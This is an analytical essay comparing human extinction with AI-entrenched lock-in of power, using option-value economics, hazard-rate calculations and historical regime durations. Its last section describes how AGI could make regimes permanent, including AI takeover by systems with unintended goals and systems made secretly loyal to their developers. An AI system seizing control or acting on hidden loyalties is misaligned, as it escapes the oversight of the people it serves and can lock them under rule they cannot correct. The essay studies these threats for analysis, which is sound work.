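# Irreversibility as a criterion for comparing AI-entrenched power with human extinction

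## What is being compared, and what "irreversible" means

Irreversibility is one of the main reasons people give for ranking human extinction above the other dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Societies have recovered from wars, depressions and bad governments, but humanity could not recover from extinction. Several philosophers and AI researchers have replied that AI could also make a government, a distribution of wealth or a set of values last about as long as civilisation does. If they are right, extinction is not the only irreversible outcome, so irreversibility alone cannot justify ranking it first.

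### The outcomes and their rankings

Five outcomes matter for the comparison. In human extinction, everyone dies, whether the cause is AI systems or people using weapons that AI helped them build. In an AI takeover, AI systems with goals their makers did not intend seize control of the world. Some takeovers would kill everyone and so count as extinction, but humans might survive others. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) imagine an AI that takes power, creates a future of almost no value and conserves *Homo sapiens* the way people have conserved giant pandas.

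In the other outcomes, some humans stay in charge. A dictator or small group might use AI to rule permanently. Unequal wealth might become fixed, for instance if whoever is richest when space settlement begins buys up the star systems and can defend them from then on. Or human culture might lose its variety until one set of values and customs remains, with little left from which another could develop. Concentrated power and inequality are standard examples of systemic harms, meaning large social harms that arise from how people and institutions use AI.

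The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did the most to popularize the idea of existential risk, argued that anyone who wants to maximize expected total wellbeing should make reducing that risk "priority number one, two, three and four". A narrower view is that extinction itself should come first, because the effects of everything else eventually fade. The philosopher William MacAskill rejects both rankings. He and Assadi think that some values, institutions or distributions of power are at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to die out, and they want work on those outcomes to be a priority alongside existential risk. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades and stay under human control, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and they prioritize systemic harms over catastrophes.

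### Existential catastrophe

Bostrom's priority covers more than extinction. His definition, which Hilary Greaves quotes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), covers both the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and a permanent and drastic loss of that life's potential to develop well. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) has a shorter version, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

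On either definition, human extinction is not sufficient for an existential catastrophe. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run out of usable energy, so only an early extinction can be the catastrophe. Greaves adds that *Homo sapiens* might evolve into another species, or give way to beings with as much intelligence and capacity for wellbeing, and that this need not be a loss from an impartial standpoint. Extinction is not necessary either. The survivors of a nuclear war might live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation, or an oppressive regime might take permanent control of the whole world. In the usual short definition, human extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, "extinction" therefore has to mean an early extinction after which nothing comparable replaces humanity.

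On Greaves's reading, a state can be "permanent" enough to count as a catastrophe under that definition while leaving a small chance of escape. Greaves concludes that humanity's potential has to mean expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. The example is a world dictatorship that will very probably last until humans die out, but has about a 1% chance of falling. If potential meant the value of the best future still possible, this dictatorship would not reduce it, since a good future remains possible. Even extinction would not reduce it, because a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle put humanity back together atom by atom.

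Whether an outcome is permanent doesn't depend on whether people know it is. In another of Greaves's cases, AI has made a dictatorship unshakeable, but only the dictator's inner circle knows this, and a resistance movement goes on hoping for generations. The catastrophe still happened when the dictatorship took over. In the opposite case, a regime looks permanent but collapses in a decade. Someone ranking these risks beforehand can only estimate the probability that an outcome would be permanent.

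Greaves also describes a temporary catastrophe that, with enough victims, would be as bad as extinction. A sadist creates an astronomical number of people this century, all of whom live in torment, but by 2200 the sadist is dead and life has returned to normal. Greaves calls the case unrealistic, and regards a permanence condition as an optional way to direct attention to the dangers people actually worry about. But if a short catastrophe can in principle be as bad as a permanent one, permanence matters mostly because a longer loss adds up to more.

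### Two useful senses of "irreversible"

Taken literally, "irreversible" describes every loss, because time runs one way, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. Whether an act counts as reversible also depends on how one describes it. A government that builds a highway can tear it up later, but it can never recover the other uses it might have made of the land in the meantime. Many permanent losses, such as the loss of wisdom teeth, also matter too little to call for special precautions. Sunstein's first suggestion is that irreversibility makes an already serious harm more serious.

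Sunstein then separates two stronger meanings that people give the word "irreversible." The first comes from economics and concerns flexibility. Regulators who do not yet know how bad a loss would be have a reason to pay something now to keep their choice open, and economists call the value of keeping it open "option value." The second comes from environmental ethics and concerns uniqueness. People who mourn a lost species of tiger mean that the loss is large, but also that the species had no substitute and that no sum of money is the same kind of thing. Sunstein adds that a unique good need not be infinitely valuable, since people trade such goods against others all the time.

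The five outcomes fit these two ideas unevenly. Extinction fits both, because it ends every human choice and destroys things that have no substitute. A uniform culture fits the idea of uniqueness best, because a dead language or a forgotten way of life is like an extinct species, and new variety would not bring it back. Inequality is close to the other extreme, since money is about the most replaceable good. A government with the power and the will to redistribute wealth could quickly undo much of the inequality, so the danger is that nobody will have both. Permanent rule by a small group and AI takeover with survivors also mainly take away flexibility, though the lives people spend under them cannot be recovered.

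Sunstein doubts that any sharp line divides the reversible from the irreversible. People can restore many damaged places, even forests, at a price, and the useful question is often how high the price is. A later paper, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein 2018), allows for losses that people can partly but not adequately repair. A workable definition has to allow for these degrees, so an outcome is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it would take a prohibitive cost or a very long time. Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word and asks whether each is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. The definition given here is partly evaluative, because calling a cost prohibitive involves a judgement about what would be worth paying.

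"A very long time" also needs a scale, which researchers often leave out. *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes* (Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 91 scientific articles that made substantive use of these terms and found that only about a quarter defined them. Some articles used "irreversible" relatively, for changes that will not reverse on a timescale that matters to people, though they might over a longer one. Others used it categorically, for changes such as extinction that nothing can reverse. Much of the disagreement about AI comes from the same ambiguity, because a regime that lasts 300 years is irreversible for everyone who lives under it but brief in the history of a species.

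### States that nobody can leave and states that nobody will

A state of affairs can last for different reasons. After extinction, no humans remain to change anything. A dictator with a loyal army of machines could call free elections tomorrow but never does. Voters in a very unequal democracy could tax and redistribute, but only after a political fight that may take decades and that many of them would rather avoid. Such inequality is hard to reverse, but calling it irreversible is usually an exaggeration.

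A dictator who is unwilling to change course leaves subjects more chance of escape than one who is unable to, because an unwilling ruler may be persuaded, grow bored or fall out with an ally. As long as the ruler stays unwilling, the difference matters little to them in practice. If a takeover leaves humans alive, they are unable to end it, and the AI systems could end it but don't want to. A claim that an outcome is irreversible is therefore incomplete unless it specifies for whom.

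Researchers on AI and the long-term future mostly call this lock-in, and definitions of it have run into that difficulty. *The Precipice* describes lock-in as a condition in which key aspects of civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) objects that this requires saying who is supposed to be able to make the change, which is hard when the powerful actors may be AI systems designed to dislike certain changes. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can.) The paper instead defines lock-in by uncertainty. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards, with far fewer outcomes still having any real probability.

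The probability Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have in mind is roughly the forecast, rather than the public's or the rulers', of an extremely well-informed observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations but still treats things like the weather as random. By this test, Greaves's secretly unshakeable dictatorship is a lock-in even though its subjects don't know it is unshakeable. Their paper explicitly counts human extinction as a lock-in too, along with a future in which independent groups leave for space in different directions, after which nobody can ever again coordinate all of humanity.

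This definition doesn't imply that lock-in is bad. Finnveden and his co-authors think it might be good to make some basic human rights secure for a very long time, and that some stability may be necessary to keep worse values from taking hold for good. They also admit that the definition has a weakness, because it doesn't distinguish a person who rashly locks in their current best guess about how society should look from a society that has thought for centuries and remains open to argument but is unlikely to change its mind.

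MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows, but still finds the term "lock-in" awkward. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, he notes that the term suggests a state with no exit. It therefore leaves out rulers who could change society but will not, which he regards as some of the central cases. Defining a locked-in state as one that persists with high probability does not fix this. A loose standard for what counts as persisting includes cases that nobody would call lock-in, while a strict one excludes a society that can never escape a cycle of boom and bust. The definition may also miss events that have lasting effects even though no institution lasts. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world after superintelligent AI arrived, that country's form of government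 might change many times, but the long-run future could still depend on which country it was.

MacAskill prefers the term "persistent path-dependence". Path dependence means that later outcomes depend on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. He calls it persistent when the effect might easily not have occurred, lasts in expectation for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, and changes in a predictable direction how valuable we should expect the future to be. He regards lock-in, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it, as a large amount of predictable path dependence, with no sharp threshold. For a regime or a distribution of wealth, it is usually enough to define lock-in as an event after which that feature of society is very unlikely to change again.

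### Permanence as a quantity

"A meaningful fraction of the time" is something one can calculate. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, calls a state persistent when there is a low probability, per unit of time, that the world leaves it. For a regime or any other lasting state of affairs, that probability per year is its hazard rate, $h$. If the hazard rate never changes, the chance that the state is still in place after $T$ years is

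$$P(T) = e^{-hT}$$

and the state lasts $1/h$ years on average. A regime with one chance in 200 of ending each year therefore has a mean duration of 200 years. To find how much of some longer period $H$ the state can be expected to fill, one averages $P(T)$ over that period:

$$\text{expected share} = \frac{1}{H}\int_0^H e^{-hT}\,dT = \frac{1-e^{-hH}}{hH}$$

The table applies these formulas to a horizon of one million years. The hazard rates are illustrative, not estimates of how durable any actual regime is.

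| Chance of ending, per year | Mean duration | Chance of lasting the full million years | Expected share of the million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 200 years | practically zero | 0.02% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | practically zero | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 0.005% | 10% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million years | 37% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million years | 90% | 95% |

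A state that never ends fills 100% of the period. A regime with a mean duration of 200 years fills only a tiny fraction of it, though those 200 years would be terrible. But a regime does not have to be eternal to belong in the same class as extinction. One with a mean duration of a million years would probably end before the period does, yet on average it would still fill nearly two thirds of the period. A yes-or-no test of irreversibility leaves out how much of the period an outcome fills.

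The choice of horizon matters as much as the hazard rate. Over a century, the regime with a mean duration of 200 years fills about 79% of the time, so someone who cares mainly about people now alive has little reason to distinguish it from a permanent one. According to Tarsney, the Sun will make the Earth too hot for complex life in about 500 million years. Over that span, even a regime with a mean duration of a million years fills only 0.2% of the time. People who agree about how long a dictatorship would last may therefore disagree about whether it would be "permanent" because they are using different horizons.

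A constant hazard rate is a simplification, and it may mislead badly for AI-backed regimes, partly because nobody knows the rate. Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that when there is a spread of possible hazard rates, things that have already lasted long tend to last longer, even if each one's own rate never changes. A modest chance of extreme durability can therefore dominate the estimate of a regime's expected share of the future. Suppose, for illustration, that a new regime is equally likely to have a mean duration of 200 years or of a million. Its expected share of the next million years is about 32%, the average of the shares in the two cases. Averaging the two hazard rates first would give 0.04%, which is several hundred times too low. If the regime were still there after 1,000 years, the odds that it was the durable kind would have risen from even to roughly 150 to 1.

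The hazard rate can also decline over time. MacAskill describes a world government that is secure for ten years, uses them to make itself secure for another twenty, and uses those to gain forty more. He calls this lock-in escape velocity. The chance of surviving depends on the sum of the hazards over time, and if they shrink fast enough, that sum stays finite and leaves some chance of surviving forever. Take a regime that begins with a 5% yearly chance of falling, again an invented figure. At a constant rate it would last 20 years on average. If its rulers halve the rate every ten years, it has about a 49% chance of never falling. Technology or outside enemies could also push the rate up, so a calculation based on today's rate can overestimate or underestimate how long a regime will last.

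Duration also depends on what is being measured. MacAskill cares more about whether values persist than about whether a particular ruler or regime does, and the two can have very different hazard rates. If an autocracy lasts 200 years on average and another autocracy replaces it nine times out of ten, autocracy itself lasts about 2,000 years on average.

Tarsney points out that the gain from preventing a bad state depends on how long the alternative would last, as well as on how long the bad state would last. Suppose the bad state ends at rate $h$ and the good state collapses into it at rate $k$. The difference that prevention makes then fades as $e^{-(h+k)T}$ over $T$ years, and lasts $1/(h+k)$ years on average. If a free world has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of falling under an equally durable dictatorship, preventing a million-year dictatorship today gains about a thousand years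 of freedom. The same holds for extinction. If nothing ever takes humanity's place, $h$ is zero, but if humanity still faces a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction each year, avoiding extinction today adds about a thousand years to its expected future.

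## Why irreversibility adds weight to a risk

A longer loss adds up to more, but economists have another reason to take extra care over irreversible steps, which applies even when nobody knows yet whether the result will be a loss. People usually learn more as time passes. An irreversible step prevents them from acting on what they learn, and this is a loss in addition to any other harm the step causes.

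Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974) and Claude Henry (1974) showed that planners who replace each unknown payoff with its average, as ordinary cost-benefit analysis does, will take irreversible steps too readily. They studied decisions such as whether to clear a wilderness, and Michael Hanemann (1989) later refined the analysis.

### The two-period model

Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, sets out the idea in a two-period model. In the first period, a decision-maker either takes an irreversible step ($x_1 = 1$) or waits ($x_1 = 0$). Waiting leaves the choice open in the second period, while taking the step forces $x_2 = 1$. Welfare is $u_1(x_1)$ in the first period and $u_2(x_1, x_2, \theta)$ in the second, where $\theta$ is whatever the decision-maker doesn't know at first, such as how dangerous a technology will turn out to be. The decision-maker learns $\theta$ between the two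 periods.

The value of waiting depends on what the decision-maker can do in the second period:

$$V^n(0) = u_1(0) + E\,u_2(0,0,\theta)$$

$$V^p(0) = u_1(0) + \max_{x_2} E\,u_2(0,x_2,\theta)$$

$$V^l(0) = u_1(0) + E \max_{x_2} u_2(0,x_2,\theta)$$

$E$ is the expected value. The superscript $n$ ("never") means that a decision-maker who doesn't take the step now can't take it later. With $p$ ("postpone"), they can still take it later but expect to know no more than before. With $l$ ("learn"), they find out the truth before picking the better course. The formulas for $V^p$ and $V^l$ differ only in whether the choice comes before or after the uncertainty is resolved.

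Traeger splits the benefit of waiting into two parts. Quasi-option value, $V^l(0) - V^p(0)$, is the value of learning once the decision-maker has postponed the step. Simple option value, $V^p(0) - V^n(0)$, is the value of being able to take the step later, without new information. Neither can be negative, because the decision-maker can always ignore the information or decline to take the step later.

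Taking the step now has the same value, $V(1) = u_1(1) + E\,u_2(1,1,\theta)$, in all three cases, because it leaves nothing to decide later. The usual net present value of the step is $V(1) - V^n(0)$. Subtracting the two option values from it gives $V(1) - V^l(0)$, the true advantage of acting now over waiting. So the decision-maker should act now only if

$$\text{net present value} > \text{quasi-option value} + \text{simple option value}.$$

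In an example with invented numbers, a government can hand its army over to AI systems that it could never remove. Handing it over now yields 10 in the first period and then, with equal chance, either +100 or −80 in the second. Waiting yields 0 in the first period, and the government can then make the same choice with the same second-period payoffs. If it never hands the army over, it gets 0.

| Course of action | Expected value |
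|---|---|
| Act now | 10 + ½(100) − ½(80) = 20 |
| Never act | 0 |
| Wait, then choose without new information | ½(100) − ½(80) = 10 |
| Wait, then choose knowing the truth | ½(100) + ½(0) = 50 |

Waiting is better than acting here, because the simple option value of 10 and the quasi-option value of 40 add up to 50, while the net present value of acting is 20. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would favour going ahead because that net present value is positive. The whole gain from learning comes from the bad case, where a government that has waited avoids losing 80.

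The term "option value" has caused some confusion. In finance, it often means the net gain from being free to wait and learn, compared with having to choose now or never. In this example, that gain is 50 − 20 = 30. Fisher (1997) argued in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that this was equivalent to the environmental economists' quasi-option value, but as Traeger notes, Mensink and Requate later showed that the two differ.

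Waiting isn't always better. In another of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and then pays either 4 or nothing, with equal chance. If the decision-maker values a payoff one period later at a fraction $\beta$ of its value now, the project is worth 1 today, while waiting to learn the payoff is worth $1.5\beta$. If $\beta$ is below two thirds, the decision-maker should go ahead now, even though the step is irreversible.

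The weight that irreversibility adds in practice varies a great deal. In *Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1989) worked through a partly hypothetical case about a perennial wild relative of maize that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. They put the expected future benefits of developing its habitat at about $3.1 billion, against $0.8 billion for preserving it. Even so, the chance to find out first whether breeders could use the plant was worth about $0.33 billion, so development should go ahead at once only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

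Two studies described in the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, differ on how much it is worth to be able to learn more before making an irreversible decision. For forests in Costa Rica, Bulte and colleagues found that uncertainty justified somewhat more conservation, but that this mattered much less than ordinary disputes about what the forests were worth. In a survey of only 158 people in Iowa about cleaning up a local lake, Corrigan and colleagues found that respondents wanted over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement in return for giving up a year's chance to learn more. Neither result gives a figure for AI, and there is no standard premium to apply.

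### An option is worth something only to those who can use it

In the example, the government learns the truth and is then free to act on it. Suppose instead that it can use what it learns only with probability $q$, and otherwise goes by the original odds. Waiting is then worth

$$50q + 10(1-q) = 10 + 40q,$$

which beats the 20 from acting now only if $q$ is greater than 1/4. If a government that cannot use the news cannot act at all, waiting is worth only $50q$, and $q$ has to be greater than 2/5.

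The information is equally good in every version of the example, but whether anyone can act on it varies. Fisher and Hanemann (1986) make the same point about pollution in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, arguing that later observations have no economic value if they cannot affect later decisions "because the policymaker lacks freedom of action". An option has value only to someone who can exercise it. Estimating what survival or delay is worth therefore requires asking who will make decisions afterwards and how free they will be.

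### When the argument for caution holds

When people expect to learn more, they should make a first choice that keeps more of their later choices open. Economists call this the irreversibility effect. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, note that it is well established for all-or-nothing decisions. For decisions of degree, such as how much of a forest to clear, earlier economists had found conditions under which the effect seemed to fail. Narain and her colleagues argue that it holds more widely than this earlier work suggested, and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

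The argument holds only if the uncertainty will shrink over time. If nobody will ever know more than they do now, quasi-option value is zero and, as the OECD chapter points out, there is no benefit in waiting for information. The argument also depends on how people learn. In most of these models, the information arrives whatever the decision-maker does, through research or the passage of time. But sometimes people learn about a danger mainly by running the risk, and Fisher and Hanemann acknowledge in a footnote that this weakens the case for early control. Some of what people want to know about advanced AI is probably like this, because it concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

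The irreversible step must also be avoidable, and it may be a failure to act. Fisher and Hanemann describe lakes that fill with algae after years of polluted inflow. Even when the pollution falls, the trout may never come back, because a less desirable fish has taken their place. Fisher and Hanemann call a period "critical" if the authorities expect that, if they don't step in during that period, stepping in later would never be worthwhile, whatever they learn. The prospect of learning then strengthens the case for acting immediately.

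The result is less clear if the damage becomes irreversible only after a lag. The authorities can still use what they learn in the meantime, so the prospect of learning might strengthen or weaken the case for acting at once. Fisher and Hanemann suspect that it usually strengthens the case, but they regard this as a question for case studies. The lag matters for AI because some of the feared outcomes would come on gradually. A coup by people who control an army of machines might leave no time to respond, but a slow concentration of wealth would give voters years to respond. The case for acting today would then depend on how quickly voters were losing their power to respond.

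The last condition is that the precaution should not cause irreversible losses of its own, and climate policy shows how easily it can. According to *What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change* (Pindyck 2020), carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for centuries, which is a reason to cut emissions early. But the money spent on cutting emissions mostly can't be recovered, which is a reason to wait until people know more. Pindyck concludes that the net effect is ambiguous. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck 1998) describes a model by Charles Kolstad with the same result. If controls involve no unrecoverable costs, faster learning means that society should pollute less at the start. If some costs are unrecoverable, the effect could go either way.

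In the extreme case of the two-period model, holding back is also permanent, so the government in the example can no longer reach the 50. It has to choose between 20 for acting now and 0 for never acting, and it should act. When both courses are completely irreversible, learning more later has no value for the decision, which then depends on how likely and how large the losses are on each side.

Some choices about AI may risk an irreversible outcome whichever option is taken. A world authority strong enough to stop anyone from building dangerous AI might reduce the risk of extinction, but it might also be impossible to remove. Refusing to create one would avoid that danger but leave the risk of extinction higher. A rule to avoid irreversible outcomes is therefore not enough to decide between the two.

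### Precaution in law

Lawmakers have treated irreversibility as a special consideration since at least the 1970s, though they rarely specify how much weight it should have. Under Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, as quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Because of the word "or", the principle on a literal reading covers even a trivial loss if it is permanent, though the requirement that measures be cost-effective narrows its scope.

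The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to consider environmental effects before they commit to an action, but it doesn't require them to choose the less harmful course. As Sunstein quoted it in 2008, the Act required agencies to discuss "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that a proposed action would involve. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, explained in 1989 that officials are less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than to stop one that has just begun. A late study may therefore change nothing, even if it is excellent. In the model's terms, the officials have learned the truth but their $q$ has fallen.

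Sunstein's proposed Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle turns option value into a rule for regulators. Keeping an option open may require spending money or taking a precaution that slows something down. But Sunstein (2006) warns in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* that regulation can itself cause irreversible harm. Courts have faced this problem. Some US appeals courts used to presume that environmental damage was irreparable and that they should therefore halt the project responsible, unless halting it would do irreparable damage too. For example, closing a logging road could keep out crews removing diseased trees and let the infection spread. In 1987 the Supreme Court rejected the presumption and told judges to weigh the harms on both sides.

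The EU AI Act makes reversibility a factor in deciding which uses of AI count as high-risk. *Article 7* lets the European Commission add uses to the Act's high-risk list, which covers areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. Under the 2024 text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Commission must consider, among other factors, how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome produced with an AI system, given the technical means available. Outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily reversible. The first substantive amendment to the Act, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), postponed many of the obligations for high-risk systems. For the listed uses, Article 7 now applies from 2 December 2027.

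This test is much broader than the one people have in mind when they compare AI risks with extinction. A single unlawful denial of a job and the permanent loss of free elections would both fail it, since both harm fundamental rights. That breadth makes sense for deciding which products need supervision, but it doesn't help rank irreversible harms.

### Whether survival keeps the other options open

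Bostrom made the best-known option-value argument about extinction in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He argued that people may be deeply confused about what is ultimately valuable. If so, they have a strong reason to preserve humanity's ability to find out and to steer the future accordingly. Ord reasons similarly in *The Precipice*. He wants humanity to reduce existential risk to a low level and keep it there, then take its time over a "long reflection" about what kind of future to aim for.

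People who put extinction first can base their argument on irreversibility. As long as some people survive, they can notice what went wrong and fix it, so in Traeger's notation extinction is the step that forces $x_2 = 1$. The argument has some force even for people who doubt that humanity's future will be good. If later generations conclude that humanity should not spread through space, or even that it should die out, they can act on that conclusion, but no one could reverse extinction once it had happened.

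But Bostrom and Ord also count an unshakeable tyranny as an existential catastrophe, so their reasoning applies equally to it. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues for delaying any lock-in of values because keeping options open is valuable. That argument supports putting extinction first only if we add the premise that survivors will generally be able to correct their other mistakes. People under a locked-in regime may be unable to do so, even if they understand exactly what is wrong. Some people who prioritise systemic harms worry that AI will erode the ability to correct mistakes well before any regime is secure.

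In the worked example, all of the gain from learning comes from the bad case, so the value of waiting depends on how free people are to act in that case. Suppose they can act on what they learn 90% of the time if things go well, but only 10% of the time if things go badly. On average they are free half the time, and putting $q = 0.5$ into the formula would make waiting worth 30. Its true value is 14, less than the 20 from acting at once, because people in the bad case are seldom free to stop the loss of 80. Lock-in has this pattern when the regime itself is what went wrong. An estimate based on how well societies usually correct their mistakes will then overstate the option value of survival.

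All else equal, extinction is slightly worse than a lock-in with a small chance of escape, as a defender of the extinction-first view can point out. The dictatorship Greaves describes has a 1% chance of falling, so its subjects have some hope that extinction would rule out. But in the example, a 1% chance of being able to act on the truth cuts the value of learning it from 40 to 0.4. A lock-in of that kind therefore destroys 99% as much of this option's value as extinction would.

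Another reply is that the rulers would still hold the option even if their subjects didn't. A dictator who means well but is mistaken about the facts might learn the truth and change course. The model supports this reply only when the later decision-maker wants the same things as the earlier one, because the proof that learning never hurts assumes that both maximise the same welfare. Rulers with bad values might regard the outcome that everyone else counts as a loss of 80 as a success. If they wanted the exact opposite of what the earlier government wanted, they would take the step only in the bad case, and leaving them the choice would be worth −40. People who expect such rulers may do better to bind them in advance. Sunstein calls the benefit of doing so "precommitment value" and gives constitutions as an example.

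The most persuasive reply is that most futures in which humanity survives may not be locked in. Suppose that a fifth of them are, so that nobody in them can correct anything, and that in the rest people can act on what they learn 60% of the time, whether things go well or badly. If lock-in is no more common when things go badly, the overall chance that people can act in that case is 48%, and waiting is worth about 29, still well above 20. On these figures, survival is worth a lot as an option, but preventing lock-in is also worth something for the same reason, since the value of waiting would rise to 34 if no futures were locked in. Option value can therefore favour preventing extinction over preventing lock-in as the first priority only to the extent that people could escape the regimes AI might make possible.

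## How AI could make political power permanent

Few governments have lasted even a thousand years, which suggests that people would eventually escape a regime built on AI too. Those who expect otherwise argue that AI could remove what brought down earlier regimes.

### What has ended regimes so far

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman discuss four of these causes: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of rulers, new technologies that favour new values, and internal revolt. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Outsiders can also weaken a regime without invading it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that members of the Soviet Communist Party lost faith in their system because people in freer countries were visibly richer and happier. New technologies usually take longer to have an effect. Farming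 brought people into larger groups, which favoured hierarchy over equality, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Coups and revolutions often depend on the regime's own soldiers and police, who may lead the revolt or decline to stop it.

*When Dictators Die*, by the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, concludes that an autocrat's natural death in office rarely opens the way to a change of regime. They looked at all 79 autocrats who died this way between 1946 and 2012. As they report in Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?*, the regime was still in place a year later in 87% of cases and five years later in 76%. When leaders left in other ways, such as coups, revolts or term limits, the figures were 43% and 32%. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, since many revolts aim to end the regime, while a leader who dies in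 office has usually outlasted his enemies.

Anders Sandberg, who studies the long-term future, has estimated that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer. Death may do more to change what a regime stands for than to limit how long dictators rule. Caplan considers succession by far the largest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, where the party kept power but new leaders changed its direction.

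### How long regimes have lasted

Samuel Arbesman studied 41 empires that existed between 3000 BCE and 600 CE and found that they typically lasted about 220 years. Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, did the same for 168 empires from the past five thousand years and found a mean of 298 years and a median of 210. The Pandyan dynasty in southern India and Elam in what is now Iran lasted longest, at around 2,000 years each. These figures depend partly on how historians divide history into empires. The database Ciliberti used treats Rome and Byzantium as one empire but counts every Chinese dynasty separately.

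Modern autocracies have been much less durable. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. They define a regime by the rules that determine which group its leaders come from, so Iran's last two shahs belong to one regime and the clerics who overthrew the monarchy to another. Leaders lasted about seven years on average before being ousted, and regimes lasted about twice as long. Monarchies had roughly a 2% chance of falling each year, compared with 13% for military regimes.

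Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg, in *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, found something similar for Chinese emperors from 221 BCE to 1911 CE. Half of the emperors' reigns ended within ten years. The last column of the table converts each average into a yearly risk, assuming the risk stays constant.

| What lasted | Source | Average duration | Chance of ending, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empires | Ciliberti | 298 years | about 1 in 300 |
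| Autocratic regimes, 1946–2010 | Geddes and colleagues | about 14 years | about 1 in 14 |
| Reigns of Chinese emperors | Haywood and colleagues | about 14 years | about 1 in 14 |
| Autocratic leaders, until someone ousts them | Geddes and colleagues | about 7 years | about 1 in 7 |

When an autocratic regime falls, another often replaces it. This happened in more than half of the breakdowns that Geddes and colleagues recorded, so on average people lived under autocracy for about twice as long as a single regime survived, though still only about 30 years.

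In Ciliberti's data, the risk that a reign or an empire would end stayed about the same however long it had already lasted. Ciliberti suggests that an old empire is no safer than a new one because its neighbours keep adapting too. But Marten Scheffer and colleagues analysed 324 premodern states in *The vulnerability of aging states* and found that the risk rose over the first two centuries and then levelled off. According to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*, the internal causes may include environmental damage and growing inequality. A world government would have no neighbours, so it would escape the main danger if Ciliberti is right about competition, but not if states mostly decay from within.

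For an autocracy to last a million years on average, AI would have to cut its yearly chance of falling from about 1 in 14 to 1 in a million, a roughly 70,000-fold reduction. The risks from separate causes add up, so AI would have to suppress every one of them. If it eliminated invasion, succession crises and popular revolt but left a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of collapse from a split among the rulers, the regime would last about a thousand years on average, which is extraordinarily long by historical standards but far from permanent.

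### How AGI could remove the causes

Dictators need soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse an order or change sides. AGI systems could do all these jobs, and if their makers could make them reliably loyal to the ruler, coups by the regime's own forces would stop. A popular revolt would then face an army that would not hesitate to fire. The same technology might also help someone take power. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that a head of state could deploy military AI that is loyal to one person, or that developers could make systems secretly loyal to themselves, which the government later adopts.

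Loyalty to a person becomes a problem when that person dies or changes their mind. In his Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes how a dominant country, company or alliance could instead make a whole constitution permanent. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and make enforcing it its goal. It could then let the AGI run the country, or build all its military and police systems to obey the constitution and consult the AGI when the text is unclear. It would store copies of the AGI in many places so that no single accident could destroy them all. Because a system that keeps learning might gradually change its goals, the operators would sometimes load the original to check newer versions. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could call up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant.

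Information stored this way need not decay. Suppose each of three computers has a 1-in-1,000 chance of making a particular mistake, independently of the others. A majority vote among them fails only if at least two make it, which happens about three times in a million. With five computers, the chance is about 1 in 100 million. Finnveden and his co-authors note that longer computations need more redundancy, but that the extra hardware grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it remains affordable. The copies also have to be far apart, because voting doesn't help if an earthquake hits all of them at once.

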